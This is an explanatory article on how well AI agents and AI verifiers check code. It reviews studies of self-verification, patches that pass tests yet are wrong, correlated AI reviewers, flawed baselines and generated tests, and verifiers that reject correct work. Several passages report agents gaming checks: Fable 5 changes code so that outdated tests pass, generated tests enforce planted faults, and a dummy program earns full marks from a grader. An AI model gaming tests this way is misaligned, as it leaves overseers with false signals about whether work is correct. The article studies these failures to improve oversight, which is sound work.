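The share of sound work a verifier approves, divided by the share of broken work it approves, gives a ratio for comparing verifiers without fixing a base rate. An approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by this ratio, which here is 0.81/0.494, or about 1.6. The odds before review are 1 to 3, so after an approval they are 1.6 to 3, which is the same 35%. For a worker that is right 90% of the time, the same approval would raise confidence from 90% to about 94%. To raise confidence from 25% to 90%, an approval would have to multiply the odds by 27. Even a verifier that never rejected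 sound work would have to approve fewer than 4% of broken submissions to reach that ratio.

### Why a passed check proves less than a failed one

The same imbalance appears when workers check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line. Each model attempted all 89 tasks three times.

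An agent keeps changing its work after checking it, so the final grade doesn't show whether an earlier check was right. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the first complete solution in each run that the agent could have handed in, which they call the candidate. They rebuilt the candidate by replaying the agent's commands in a fresh environment, then ran the official grader on it. They could then compare the grader's result with the outcome of the agent's first round of checks after the candidate.

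| Measure | What it asks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification trigger rate | How often does the agent check a candidate at all? | 99.5% |
| Verification outcome rate | How often does the check give a usable result? | 99.4% |
| Error detection rate | Of the wrong candidates, how many does a check expose? | 61.4% |
| Error-signal precision | When a check shows an error, how often is the candidate wrong? | 92.7% |
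| Correct pass rate | Of the correct candidates, how many pass the check? | 90.3% |
| Verification pass reliability | When a candidate passes, how often is it correct? | 51.5% |
| Repair success rate | Of the wrong candidates with an exposed error, how many end up correct? | 49.4% |

The agents nearly always checked the work, and when a check showed an error, they were right to believe it. But when a check passed, the work was correct only slightly more than half the time.

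Part of the explanation is that only 32% of candidates were correct, so even an alarm raised at random would have been right 68% of the time. The rest is that a single crash or wrong answer proves a program has a defect, while a successful check shows only that the work has the property the agent chose to test. Luo and colleagues counted a narrow success as a pass, so an agent that confirmed only that its output file existed would have "passed" a candidate with the wrong contents. Their figure for pass reliability partly reflects that rule, but it fairly describes what happens when an agent stops because such a check succeeded.

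How much a passing result proves depends on the check. In one run, the agent had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, a language whose compiler checks every step. The compiler rejected the agent's first attempt and identified the faulty line, and the agent fixed it. For that task, a successful compilation leaves almost no doubt that the work is correct. It is much weaker evidence for a web application, which may compile and still do the wrong thing on every page.

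Stronger models were not better at exposing their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its own wrong candidates, while checks by Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, exposed 70% of its own. This may be because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

The 61.4% covers only the first round of checks, and agents often checked again. GPT-5.5 was right on 49% of its candidates and 79% of its final answers, a gain of 30 points. Repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for only about 19 of those points. Most of the rest must come from wrong candidates that passed the first round but that the agent corrected later. For the strongest models, then, a bug that passes the first check may still be fixed before the final answer.

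Luo and colleagues don't break down why agents failed to repair half of the errors they had exposed. One reason may be that a repair counts only if the final work passes the whole grader, so an agent that fixes the exposed defect still fails if the candidate had another one. Agents may also fail because an error message describes a symptom, and they have to work out the cause. The repair rate varied with the model's ability, from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Models that repaired more errors also finished with higher scores (a correlation of 0.98), partly because each repaired run is also a successful run.

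Three language models labelled the data behind these figures. They got 77% to 87% of the labels right when checked against 20 runs that people had corrected by hand, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The researchers then tried to train smaller models to check their work better. A small model worked on a task until it had a candidate solution, and a stronger model took over from there to test and repair it. The researchers then trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the run. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the share of tasks solved from 46% to 63%, while training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it to 55%. Models seem to benefit from seeing how another model would examine the kinds of mistake they actually make. Across the three models trained, somewhat more of the gain came from work after the candidate solution than from better first attempts.

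### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A verifier that can run the project's tests has better evidence than the verifiers in TeamBench had, but tests can miss bugs too. Researchers who study automated bug fixing call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests meant to validate it, whether or not it is correct.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 plausible patches that three coding agents had written for the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. The researchers ran all the developers' tests and found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, broke something elsewhere in the project.

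They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. They gave a language model each agent's patch and the developers' own patch, and had it try to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. It succeeded for 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, often because the bug report didn't specify what should happen.

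They estimate from the certain cases that about 11% of all plausible patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' reported success rates by around 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be around 30%. The range is wide because, for two thirds of the suspicious patches, researchers with the correct solution, the tests and plenty of time could not tell whether the work was right, and a verifier in daily use has less information than they did.

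One of their examples shows why a reviewer would approve such a patch. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The reported error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The developers had instead corrected how the check read its input when evaluation was off, which was the source of the error.

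Half of the 22 wrong patches, like this one, did what the bug report asked but damaged something else. Among the 77 patches, differences also arose more often from behaviour the agent had added (21 cases) than from changes it had left out (4 cases). A verifier that only checks whether the patch covers each item in the request will miss most of these problems, so it also has to check what else the patch changes.

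More recent agents have the same problem, possibly on a larger scale. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 patches that the 30 highest-ranked agents had written for the same benchmark, all of which passed the official tests. A language model wrote extra tests for code near each fix that the official tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%, and the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

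The count suggesting that a fifth of accepted patches are broken is reliable only if Yu and colleagues' new tests are fair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such evidence, points out that they first found 53 tasks in which those tests depended on details of the developers' own patch. They revised or removed those tests before the main count, but some of the remaining results are still open to dispute. One debatable example is a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches fail if the password is a number, because they don't convert it to text first. The developers' patch does convert it, but the request, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on what one thinks the code was required to handle.

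### Tuning an evaluator to be stricter

If leniency is the main problem, one remedy is to tell the verifier to be stricter. Anthropic describes trying this in its application-building system. The engineer who built it found that agents praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. Using a separate agent as the evaluator didn't solve this, because it was also a language model and inclined to be generous. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the worker critical of itself.

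He read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where he disagreed with its judgement, and changed its instructions. He did this for several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. The system also made it harder for the evaluator to approve work despite a fault it had found. The evaluator scored the work on several criteria, each with a minimum, and if any score fell below its minimum, the work was sent back with an explanation.

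After tuning, the evaluator caught faults that matter to users. In a browser-based music-production program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. Both features looked finished, so a reviewer that judged from a screenshot could easily have approved them. The evaluator still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in features deep in the application, which it hadn't tested thoroughly.

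The engineer asked a single agent and the full system to each build a program for making video games. The single agent's version looked fine, but its game didn't respond to the keyboard. The full system's game was playable, but its version cost more than 20 times as much. The full system also had an agent that planned the work, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator.

The account gives no error rates, and the same engineer chose the applications, tuned the evaluator and decided when it was good enough. Nobody knows, then, how often it still approves broken work or sends back sound builds. He says an evaluator is worth paying for when the task is harder than the worker can reliably manage alone. After he moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the worker handled more of each build without help, and the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on those parts.

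### Adding a second reviewer

Another remedy is to require two approvals. If each reviewer approves 49.4% of broken work and their errors are independent, both will approve only 24% of it (0.494 × 0.494). However, a second reviewer also adds false rejections. If each wrongly rejects 19% of sound work, together they will reject 34% of it.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, though. If each reviewer approves a share a of the broken work and the correlation between their verdicts on it is ρ, both approve a share a² + ρa(1 − a) of it. The same reasoning gives the share of sound work that both approve. When 25% of the work is sound, the results are as follows.

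| Correlation | Broken work that both approve | Sound work that at least one rejects | Sound share of work with two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 24% | 34% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 27% | 40% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 49% | 19% | 35% |

Even in the best case, fewer than half of the submissions with two approvals are sound.

Two reviewers with nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some bugs are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the broken work has an obvious fault, which each reviewer misses 10% of the time, and half has a subtle one, which each misses 89% of the time. Each reviewer then approves 49.5% of the broken work. If neither influences the other, they both approve 1% of the obvious cases and 79% of the subtle ones, or 40% of all broken work. A second reviewer mostly removes errors that a single careful review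 would have caught. If both work from the same wrong assumption about the task, the second may remove none.

TeamBench's figures can be used to estimate how much models' errors overlap. To check their grader, the researchers had three models judge 285 finished runs without seeing the grader's results. The grader had passed 41 of the runs. Gemini-3 Flash passed 152, Haiku 31 and GPT-5.4 Mini 27. The three models agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

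Kappa is low here mainly because Gemini approved so many more runs than the other models, so the low value doesn't show that its verdicts were independent. The pairwise agreement figures imply that Gemini approved 30 of the 31 runs that Haiku approved. About 20 of Haiku's 31 approvals were wrong by the grader's standard, so Gemini must have shared all or all but one of those mistakes. If its verdicts on broken work had been unrelated to Haiku's, it would have shared at most about 13. A team that already had Haiku's approval would have gained almost nothing by asking Gemini as well.

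The overlap doesn't prove that the models reason in the same way. There are only 20 cases, and the models all received the same requirements and the same summary of the files, so a misleading summary could have led them all to the same mistakes. The grader may also have wrongly failed some sound work, so some of the shared mistakes may have been correct approvals.

The same exercise shows how much a model's leniency depends on the set-up. Haiku had approved 60% of broken work and rejected no sound work as a verifier within a team, but as an outside judge it approved only about 8% of the broken runs and rejected roughly three quarters of the sound ones. It agreed with the grader on 82% of runs, less than the 86% it would have scored by answering "fail" every time.

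A second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's verdict. When the researchers showed the three models the grader's result, the kappa rose from 0.07 to 0.74, and the share of runs that Gemini passed fell from 53% to 15%. A model may defer more to an official grade than to another model's opinion, but the change was large enough to make it risky to count two approvals as separate when one reviewer has read the other's conclusion.

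Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, goes further and withholds the worker's whole history from the reviewer. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that the company's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. According to Yan, review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the context that the worker has built up. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question something that the worker accepted because the user had asked for it. It also has less to read, since a worker that has spent hours on a task has a long record of commands and abandoned attempts, and models tend to make worse decisions as their input grows.

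Yan also argues that two agents running on the same model don't share a bias in the way that one person doing both jobs would. He writes that they have no ego to protect and that their behaviour depends mostly on what they have read. In his view, any bias they do share comes from training, which he assumes is of high quality. But the engineer at Anthropic found that a separate evaluator was still too generous towards another model's work. Yan doesn't measure how far the two agents' errors overlap. The reviewer finds some bugs that the worker missed, but this doesn't show how many bugs both of them miss or how many of the reviewer's warnings are mistaken.

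The two positions are compatible if the errors have different sources. A fresh context should help with mistakes that come from the worker's history, such as a wrong assumption made early in the run. It also rules out the echo verdicts seen in TeamBench, because the reviewer has no claim to repeat. It can't help with anything the model tends to overlook whatever it has read. The 25 Django patches may be an example, since they came from highly ranked agents and all left out the same conversion. For such gaps, a different model or a different kind of evidence, such as a test with unusual inputs, seems more promising than another copy of the same reviewer.

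Withholding context also has a drawback. In the online shop, a reviewer that sees only the code might ask why the shipping rule uses the total before discounts, but it couldn't tell which total the shop's terms require. To address this, Cognition sends the reviewer's findings back to Devin, which has the user's instructions and decides which findings to act on. This keeps the two agents from repeating the same argument or doing work that nobody asked for. However, the agent that wrote the bug then decides whether to fix it, and it may dismiss a correct finding for the same reason it made the mistake.

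## Checking against a baseline or contract that is itself wrong

A reviewer can read all the evidence correctly, reason well about it and still reach the wrong verdict because the standard it applies is wrong. Reviewing more carefully doesn't help, since the reviewer still applies the same standard.

A program's old behaviour is often the easiest standard to check against. Programmers who have to change old code with few tests and no reliable specification often begin by writing characterization tests. They run the program on a set of inputs, save the outputs in a file called a snapshot, and compare new outputs with it after every change. A mismatch shows that the change affected the output, and the programmer then decides whether that effect is welcome. The snapshot doesn't show whether the old output was right, so a reviewer that treats every match as correct and every mismatch as a bug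 can approve old bugs and flag intended fixes.

### One wrong total, two wrong verdicts

Suppose the online shop sells an item for €100 and charges 20% tax. A €10 coupon should come off after tax, so a customer who uses one should pay €110. The old code takes the coupon off first and adds tax to the remaining €90, so it charges €108. A developer recorded that total in a snapshot years ago.

A worker now rewrites the checkout code, and a verifier compares the new totals with the snapshot.

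| New code | Total | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the old calculation | €108 | approve | No, this is a false approval |
| Takes the coupon off after tax | €110 | reject | No, this is a false rejection |
| Ignores the coupon | €120 | reject | Yes |

When a baseline records a bug as correct behavior, the verifier approves code that reproduces the bug and reports the correct fix as a regression. A second verifier using the same baseline would make the same two mistakes, so requiring two approvals would not catch them.

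The third row shows why the team can't just throw the snapshot away. For price p, tax rate t and coupon c, the correct total is p(1 + t) − c and the old code's total is (p − c)(1 + t). They differ by ct, which is zero for any order without a coupon. If 2% of the recorded orders used a coupon, the snapshot is correct for 98% of them but wrong for every order the fix is meant to change.

The verdicts also depend on what the developer asked for. If the request was to move the code to a new language and keep every total the same, €108 is the right output, and the verifier should approve it and mention the discrepancy. If the request was to make the checkout follow the shop's terms, €108 is a bug. The snapshot is identical in both cases, so the verifier needs another source to decide whether €108 is correct.

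The other standards that a verifier might turn to can contain the same error:

| Standard | How it could come to require €108 |
|---|---|
| Existing test | The shop used to take coupons off before tax, and nobody updated the test when the terms changed. |
| Test generated from the code | A model worked out the expected total by following the old calculation. |
| Written specification | Its author misremembered the terms and wrote "price less coupon, plus tax". |
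| Earlier agent's work | An agent copied the old calculation into the invoice page last week, and the checkout now has to agree with the invoice. |

These standards can also share a source. A verifier that finds €108 in the snapshot, in a generated test and on the invoice page may count three confirmations, although all three figures come from one line of old code.

### Tests that a model generates from the code

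Researchers have known for some time that generated tests can repeat a program's bugs. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a 2025 literature review, notes that a reliable oracle must capture the intended design, not just what the code does. Another 2025 review, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, covers 178 publications and still lists this as a central challenge.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted small faults in the changed code, such as a different operator or constant, and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a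 small model, then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code and the list of changes, but not the correct new code. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to get the test to pass.

The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
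| passes | fails | enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | can't tell the versions apart | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | wrong about both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The usual procedure for generating tests makes this imbalance worse. Most tools keep a test only if it passes on the code being tested, and otherwise revise or discard it. When the code has a fault, that rule removes the tests that would reveal it. The few revealing tests in the table exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing after the last turn. Among the tests that pass on the faulty code, which an ordinary tool would have kept, 21% enforce the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

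In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so a function crashed when called normally. The generated test required the crash. A person who knew the function would probably find that odd, but a verifier that sees only a passing test would not. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, depending on the project, required an error. Even excluding all tests that required an error, there were between 2.6 and 4.3 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-revealing one.

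Such a test becomes part of the baseline for later reviews. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test through later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the rest left the study because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and the generated tests came to detect the fault in only seven cases. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. When someone fixes a fault that those tests missed, the generated test will fail, just as the shop's snapshot fails when someone corrects the coupon.

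These percentages apply only to code that already has a fault its own tests miss, so they are not the share of bad tests in an ordinary project. The faults were also artificial and simpler than many real bugs. The researchers tested only Haiku, but they suspect stronger models might do worse because those models would more reliably follow the instruction to make the test pass.

Writing the tests before the code may help. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied how the order affects the tests when agents write both. According to a summary by Charoosaei and colleagues, fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests came from faulty code. The drop fits the idea that the model treats the program's behaviour as correct, but most faults went undetected in both cases.

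Another option is to hide the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and a co-author, 2026) took 10 real bugs from a Java library and gave five models a plain description of the required behaviour, without any code. The models' expected results agreed more with the requirement than with the buggy program. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the study preliminary, and they wrote each requirement by studying how developers had fixed the bug, so the models received a description of exactly the behaviour that mattered. A real request might leave that behaviour out, for example by not mentioning coupons when asking for the checkout.

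### References that agree with themselves

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found many errors in written specifications and trusted reference programs, which seem more reliable than the code under review. In their benchmark, agents either revive scientific software that no longer runs (ten tasks) or rebuild the core of an engineering or business program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification (thirteen tasks). Hidden programs grade the results by fixed rules, so grading mistakes come from the standard or from how someone coded it, not from a model's misjudgement.

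While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers logged 28 defects in the graders. Of these, 24 made a grader reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Because graders are supposed to be right, their defects can be mistaken for the model's errors.

The researchers tested each grader by running a reference program through it. Some of the defects survived because, in some tasks, the same program had also produced the reference answers, so its output was bound to match them. The online shop would make this mistake if it validated its snapshot by running the old checkout again. Getting €108 both times would show that the checkout is consistent, but the total could still be wrong.

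One such error concerned timing in scans, the repeated cycles in which industrial control software reads its inputs and updates its outputs. The reference program contradicted a worked example in the specification. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs that were all one scan earlier than the reference. Their remedy is to work out some answers by hand from the specification and store them as a test of the reference. In the shop example, someone would calculate 100 × 1.2 − 10 = 110 without looking at the code, and the snapshot would fail at once.

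Liu and colleagues also recommend investigating whenever separately written solutions agree with each other but not with the reference. Three models once produced the same foreign-currency amounts, which differed from the expected ones because the reference applied a scale factor that the specification didn't mention. But in another case, four solutions agreed on an area and the reference was right. The program that generated the answers had repaired a shape whose outline crossed itself before measuring it, and the grading program had not, so the two were measuring different things. Models can also share a mistake, as Haiku and Gemini apparently did in TeamBench, so a team that corrected the reference whenever several models agreed on a different answer would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

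The third remedy is for contracts that nobody could satisfy. If a specification prescribes a calculation method that is accurate to about 1% but the grader requires 0.1%, every worker that follows the instructions will fail. Liu and colleagues check for this with an "achievability probe", in which they solve each case by the prescribed method and record the actual error. Its first use exposed four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet, and the researchers deleted one case because they couldn't show that its threshold was reachable.

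A standard can also be too weak. One grader gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so a program could pass with 12 of 13 circuit designs, even though its failure on the thirteenth proved mathematically that it had an error. In a more serious case, involving fluid simulation, the specification printed the exact solutions to the test problems, and the grader accepted the worker's own figure for one measure of accuracy. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could get full marks by evaluating the printed formulas and reporting an error of zero. The grader should have recomputed the figure from the program's output. The researchers withdrew their earlier claim that passing this task showed real ability to write fluid solvers.

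The 24 defects that cause false rejections and the two that cause false approvals are only the ones that researchers happened to find, so they can't be used to estimate how often either error occurs. Defects that cause false approvals are probably undercounted, because people look for the reason when a strong model fails but rarely investigate a pass.

### When an earlier agent's work becomes the standard

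An agent that continues another agent's work has to decide which parts of the existing code to preserve. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies what happens when some of that code is wrong and nobody has noticed.

The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Consecutive changes in each project were grouped until a group had altered both the tests and the program. The group became a request if the developers' new tests failed before the changes and passed after them. A language model wrote the request from those tests, with the developers' notes as a guide, but without seeing their code. Three other models then checked each request against its tests, and other model calls rewrote any that the three did not all accept.

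The worker receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests grade every submission, but nobody tells the worker the result.

The ten models tested completed about 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains, judged by whether the final code passed every test. This drop alone doesn't show that mistakes spread. A worker with an independent 95% chance of getting each request right would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that the models completed 39% of chains without any mistake along the way.

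Better evidence comes from giving a model the same request twice, once starting from its own code, which contained a mistake it had not noticed, and once starting from the developers' code at the same point.

| Model | Next request fails, own faulty code | Next request fails, developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

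The failures on faulty code exclude tests that were already failing, so they are new mistakes. The gap for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are clear. In a separate comparison limited to code that had passed the hidden tests, models built on agents' code almost as successfully as on people's, with gaps of at most 3.6 percentage points. The harm seems to come from unnoticed mistakes rather than from agents writing code that is hard to build on.

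In one of the benchmark's chains of requests, which involved a library that reads and writes data-modelling files, a request introduced a format with no colon before an item's name. Two requests later, Fable 5 had to add an unrelated function. When it ran the project's tests, two failed because they were written for the old format, which had the colon. Fable 5 recognized that the failures predated its work and were outside its task, but it added the colon anyway so that the tests would pass. All 87 tests then passed, although the code was now wrong. A verifier that relied on those tests would have rejected the code before this change and approved it afterwards. The benchmark is partly responsible, because it hid the developers' updated tests and left the outdated ones in place.

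GPT-5.6 made the opposite mistake in a library for command-line programs. Request 8 had added three ways to register a command, all using Python decorators, and each worked alone. Request 9 was to make them work together. GPT-5.6 looked through the history for behaviour it should keep, saw that the code was only one change old, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." In its new version, the three worked together, but two of them no longer worked alone. The tests for those two kept failing for the rest of the chain.

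A reviewer can't simply trust or distrust existing behaviour. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the work passed every test for the new request and broke only something that had worked before. A verifier that checked the work only against the latest request would approve all of these cases.

### Reviewing finished work without a reliable standard

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether models could find such mistakes by review. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing who had written them. The reviewers could read the code and write and run tests.

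On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They differed mainly in how strict they were:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting the wrong version and accepting the correct one in 19% of pairs, compared with 4% to 13% for the other nine models. Its approval still multiplies the odds that the work is right by only about 1.2.

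The reviewers failed even though they ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews. Those tests separated the wrong version from the correct one in at most 13% of the pairs where this could be checked. The workers had the same trouble checking their own work. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Much of this may be because a test can't catch a misunderstanding that its author shares.

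The GPT models' reviews of their own work fit that explanation. The models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct ones, so they were more lenient towards their own work but no better at judging it. Yan had argued that a separate agent running on the same model has no reason to favour the first agent's work. These reviewers didn't know which work was theirs, so they couldn't have favoured it deliberately, but they may have filled the gaps in the request the same way when reviewing as when implementing it.

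The sample was hard because workers had submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so most mistakes they could easily find were already gone. The hidden tests may also be wrong in places, since models wrote the requests from them and no person has yet checked that the two match. When two models examined 4,787 failures in the chains, they attributed 795 (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Errors at that rate would not explain the reviewers' poor results. If the same share of the "wrong" implementations were actually right, Opus 5.5 would still have accepted about 74% of the truly wrong ones.

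### Having people approve the contract

A person could approve the baseline or contract before any agent relies on it. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend this for generated tests. Before merging one, they say, a developer should compare its expected values with the specification or the description of the change, not the program's output. The best reason to do this is that the code can't settle some questions, such as whether coupons should be applied before or after tax. Errors in a baseline also persist, so a few minutes spent checking it now may prevent many wrong verdicts later.

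The objection to having people approve the contract is that it would send the work back to those who couldn't keep up with it. Cuadron and Gupta note that human review doesn't scale. In their benchmark, the median request is 493 words long and the developers' median change is 73 lines of code, so approving a full contract could take as long as reading the code. Those requests are unusually complete because they have to cover everything the hidden tests check, but a less detailed contract would leave more for agents to guess.

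Developers would also find nothing wrong with most of the tests they read. If one pull request in ten had a fault like those that Charoosaei and colleagues planted, and a tool kept one generated test for each pull request, 1% to 3% of the tests would enforce a fault at the rates they measured. A developer would have to read about 35 to 90 tests to find one. People who read that many routine tests will probably start to approve them without much thought, as the overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study increasingly did with code.

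Having models approve requests saves people's time but leaves some errors uncorrected. In the BOBA audit, the three models accepted about 75% of the requests immediately and listed 8,539 possible omissions in the rest. The requests that caused the 795 disputed failures all eventually passed this audit. Those failures are only about 1.4% of all graded submissions, so the audit may have worked well overall, but they would make up a larger share of the work a verifier rejects. Having a model turn an approved specification into tests is also unreliable, because test suites that four models wrote this way often failed correct code.

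It is more practical to ask people only about specific cases where the standards conflict. Agents can easily find and report many of these, such as when a snapshot doesn't match the shop's terms, a worker wants to change an existing test, or several independent solutions differ from the reference in the same way. The developer can then decide whether a particular order should cost €108 or €110 without reading the whole contract. The answer becomes a hand-checked test that later reviews can use.

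This eases the bottleneck without removing it, and it misses any error on which all the standards agree. The question also has to go to someone who knows what the business wants. Wang, Pradel and Liu had to leave most of their suspicious patches undecided, even though they had the developers' own patches for comparison. Cuadron and Gupta plan to have people check 80 of their requests but have not reported results, so it is still unclear how often a person would notice an error in a contract that three models had accepted.

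## Rejecting work that is correct

A verifier can reject correct work by requiring more than the contract does, even when the contract is right. In the online shop, the developer asked for free shipping on orders of €100 or more and didn't say how the checkout should display it. A verifier that looks for the text "Shipping: €0.00" will reject a page that reads "Free shipping". It might also reject a correct change because the worker edited a settings file that nobody had put off limits. It might require customers who return part of an order to pay for the shipping that was originally free, although the shop's terms don't say whether they must. Or its test program might fail to start, and the verifier might report this as a fault in the checkout.

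### Verifiers that refuse every submission

*VerifierBench* tested how well agents can write programs that check other agents' work. For each of 222 tasks, an agent received the instruction and environment that a worker would get, and wrote a program to pass or fail any attempt at the task. Some tasks involved calling the right functions, others changing the records of a simulated business or fixing code. The researchers then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden submissions. The correct ones included a reference solution, the same solution written differently, and other valid ways to do the task. The wrong ones included near misses, unfinished work and attempts to trick the verifier.

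Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct submissions and rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong ones. TeamBench's verifiers erred in the opposite direction, rejecting just 6.6% of correct work. The difference may arise because TeamBench's verifiers read the work and gave an opinion, whereas a program applies fixed conditions, and one mistaken condition is enough to reject correct work.

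The verifiers rejected correct work most often when checking business records, where on average they accepted 28% of correct submissions, compared with 40% for code and 79% for function calls. Unusual solutions explain only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score when all the models ran in the same software, accepted 57% of the alternative solutions and only 69% of the reference solutions.

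Testing a verifier only on bad work would not show whether it rejects correct work too. On the business records, GPT-5.6's verifiers accepted none of the attempts to trick them, but only 23% of the correct submissions.

Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything submitted for their task. In one batch, 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 verifiers did this. Together, the 222 verifiers accepted 64% of correct submissions and rejected 95% of wrong ones, which implies that the other 147 accepted about 97% of correct submissions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. So about two thirds of the verifiers were good, and the rest were useless even though they rejected every wrong submission.

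This clustering occurs partly because a program often checks its conditions in sequence and stops at the first failure. A mistaken condition near the start can therefore reject every submission before the program tests whether any of them work. The benchmark's design may also contribute. Many of the correct submissions for a task are variations on one solution, so a condition that rejects one will often reject them all. The same verifier might have rejected only some submissions in a more varied set.

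### The conditions that caused the rejections

The researchers read 16 of GPT-6 Astra's faulty verifiers, from 12 tasks, and traced their rejections to conditions that the tasks did not impose.

| Unjustified condition | Verifiers | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only some of the permitted ways to write a value | 5 | 35 |
| Rejects tool calls that the task lets the user make | 3 | 27 |
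| Recognizes only some of the items in a category | 3 | 27 |
| Leaves a permitted read-only tool off the list of allowed tools | 2 | 18 |
| Forbids edits to ordinary source files | 3 | 12 |

In one banking task, the worker had to apply for a credit card on a customer's behalf and record why the customer was closing an account. The verifier's list of allowed tools left out one that looks up the customer's past disputes. The lookup changes nothing, but the verifier called it an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected all nine correct submissions. In a retail task, the verifier had to find an order containing three office items. Its list of keywords included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct submissions.

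The researchers chose these 16 verifiers to explain failures they had already seen, so the table shows how verifiers come to reject correct work, but not how common each cause is. They identified the causes by reading the code, without removing each condition and rerunning the verifier, so some submissions might also have failed another check.

### Why the verifiers' own tests missed the fault

The agents could test their verifiers on sample submissions before handing the verifiers in. For eight of the 16 verifiers, this testing missed the error because the samples shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. In a task based on a Django bug, the verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. One such file contains ordinary code for database fields, and all four correct submissions edited it. The agent's sample patch edited a different file, so it passed.

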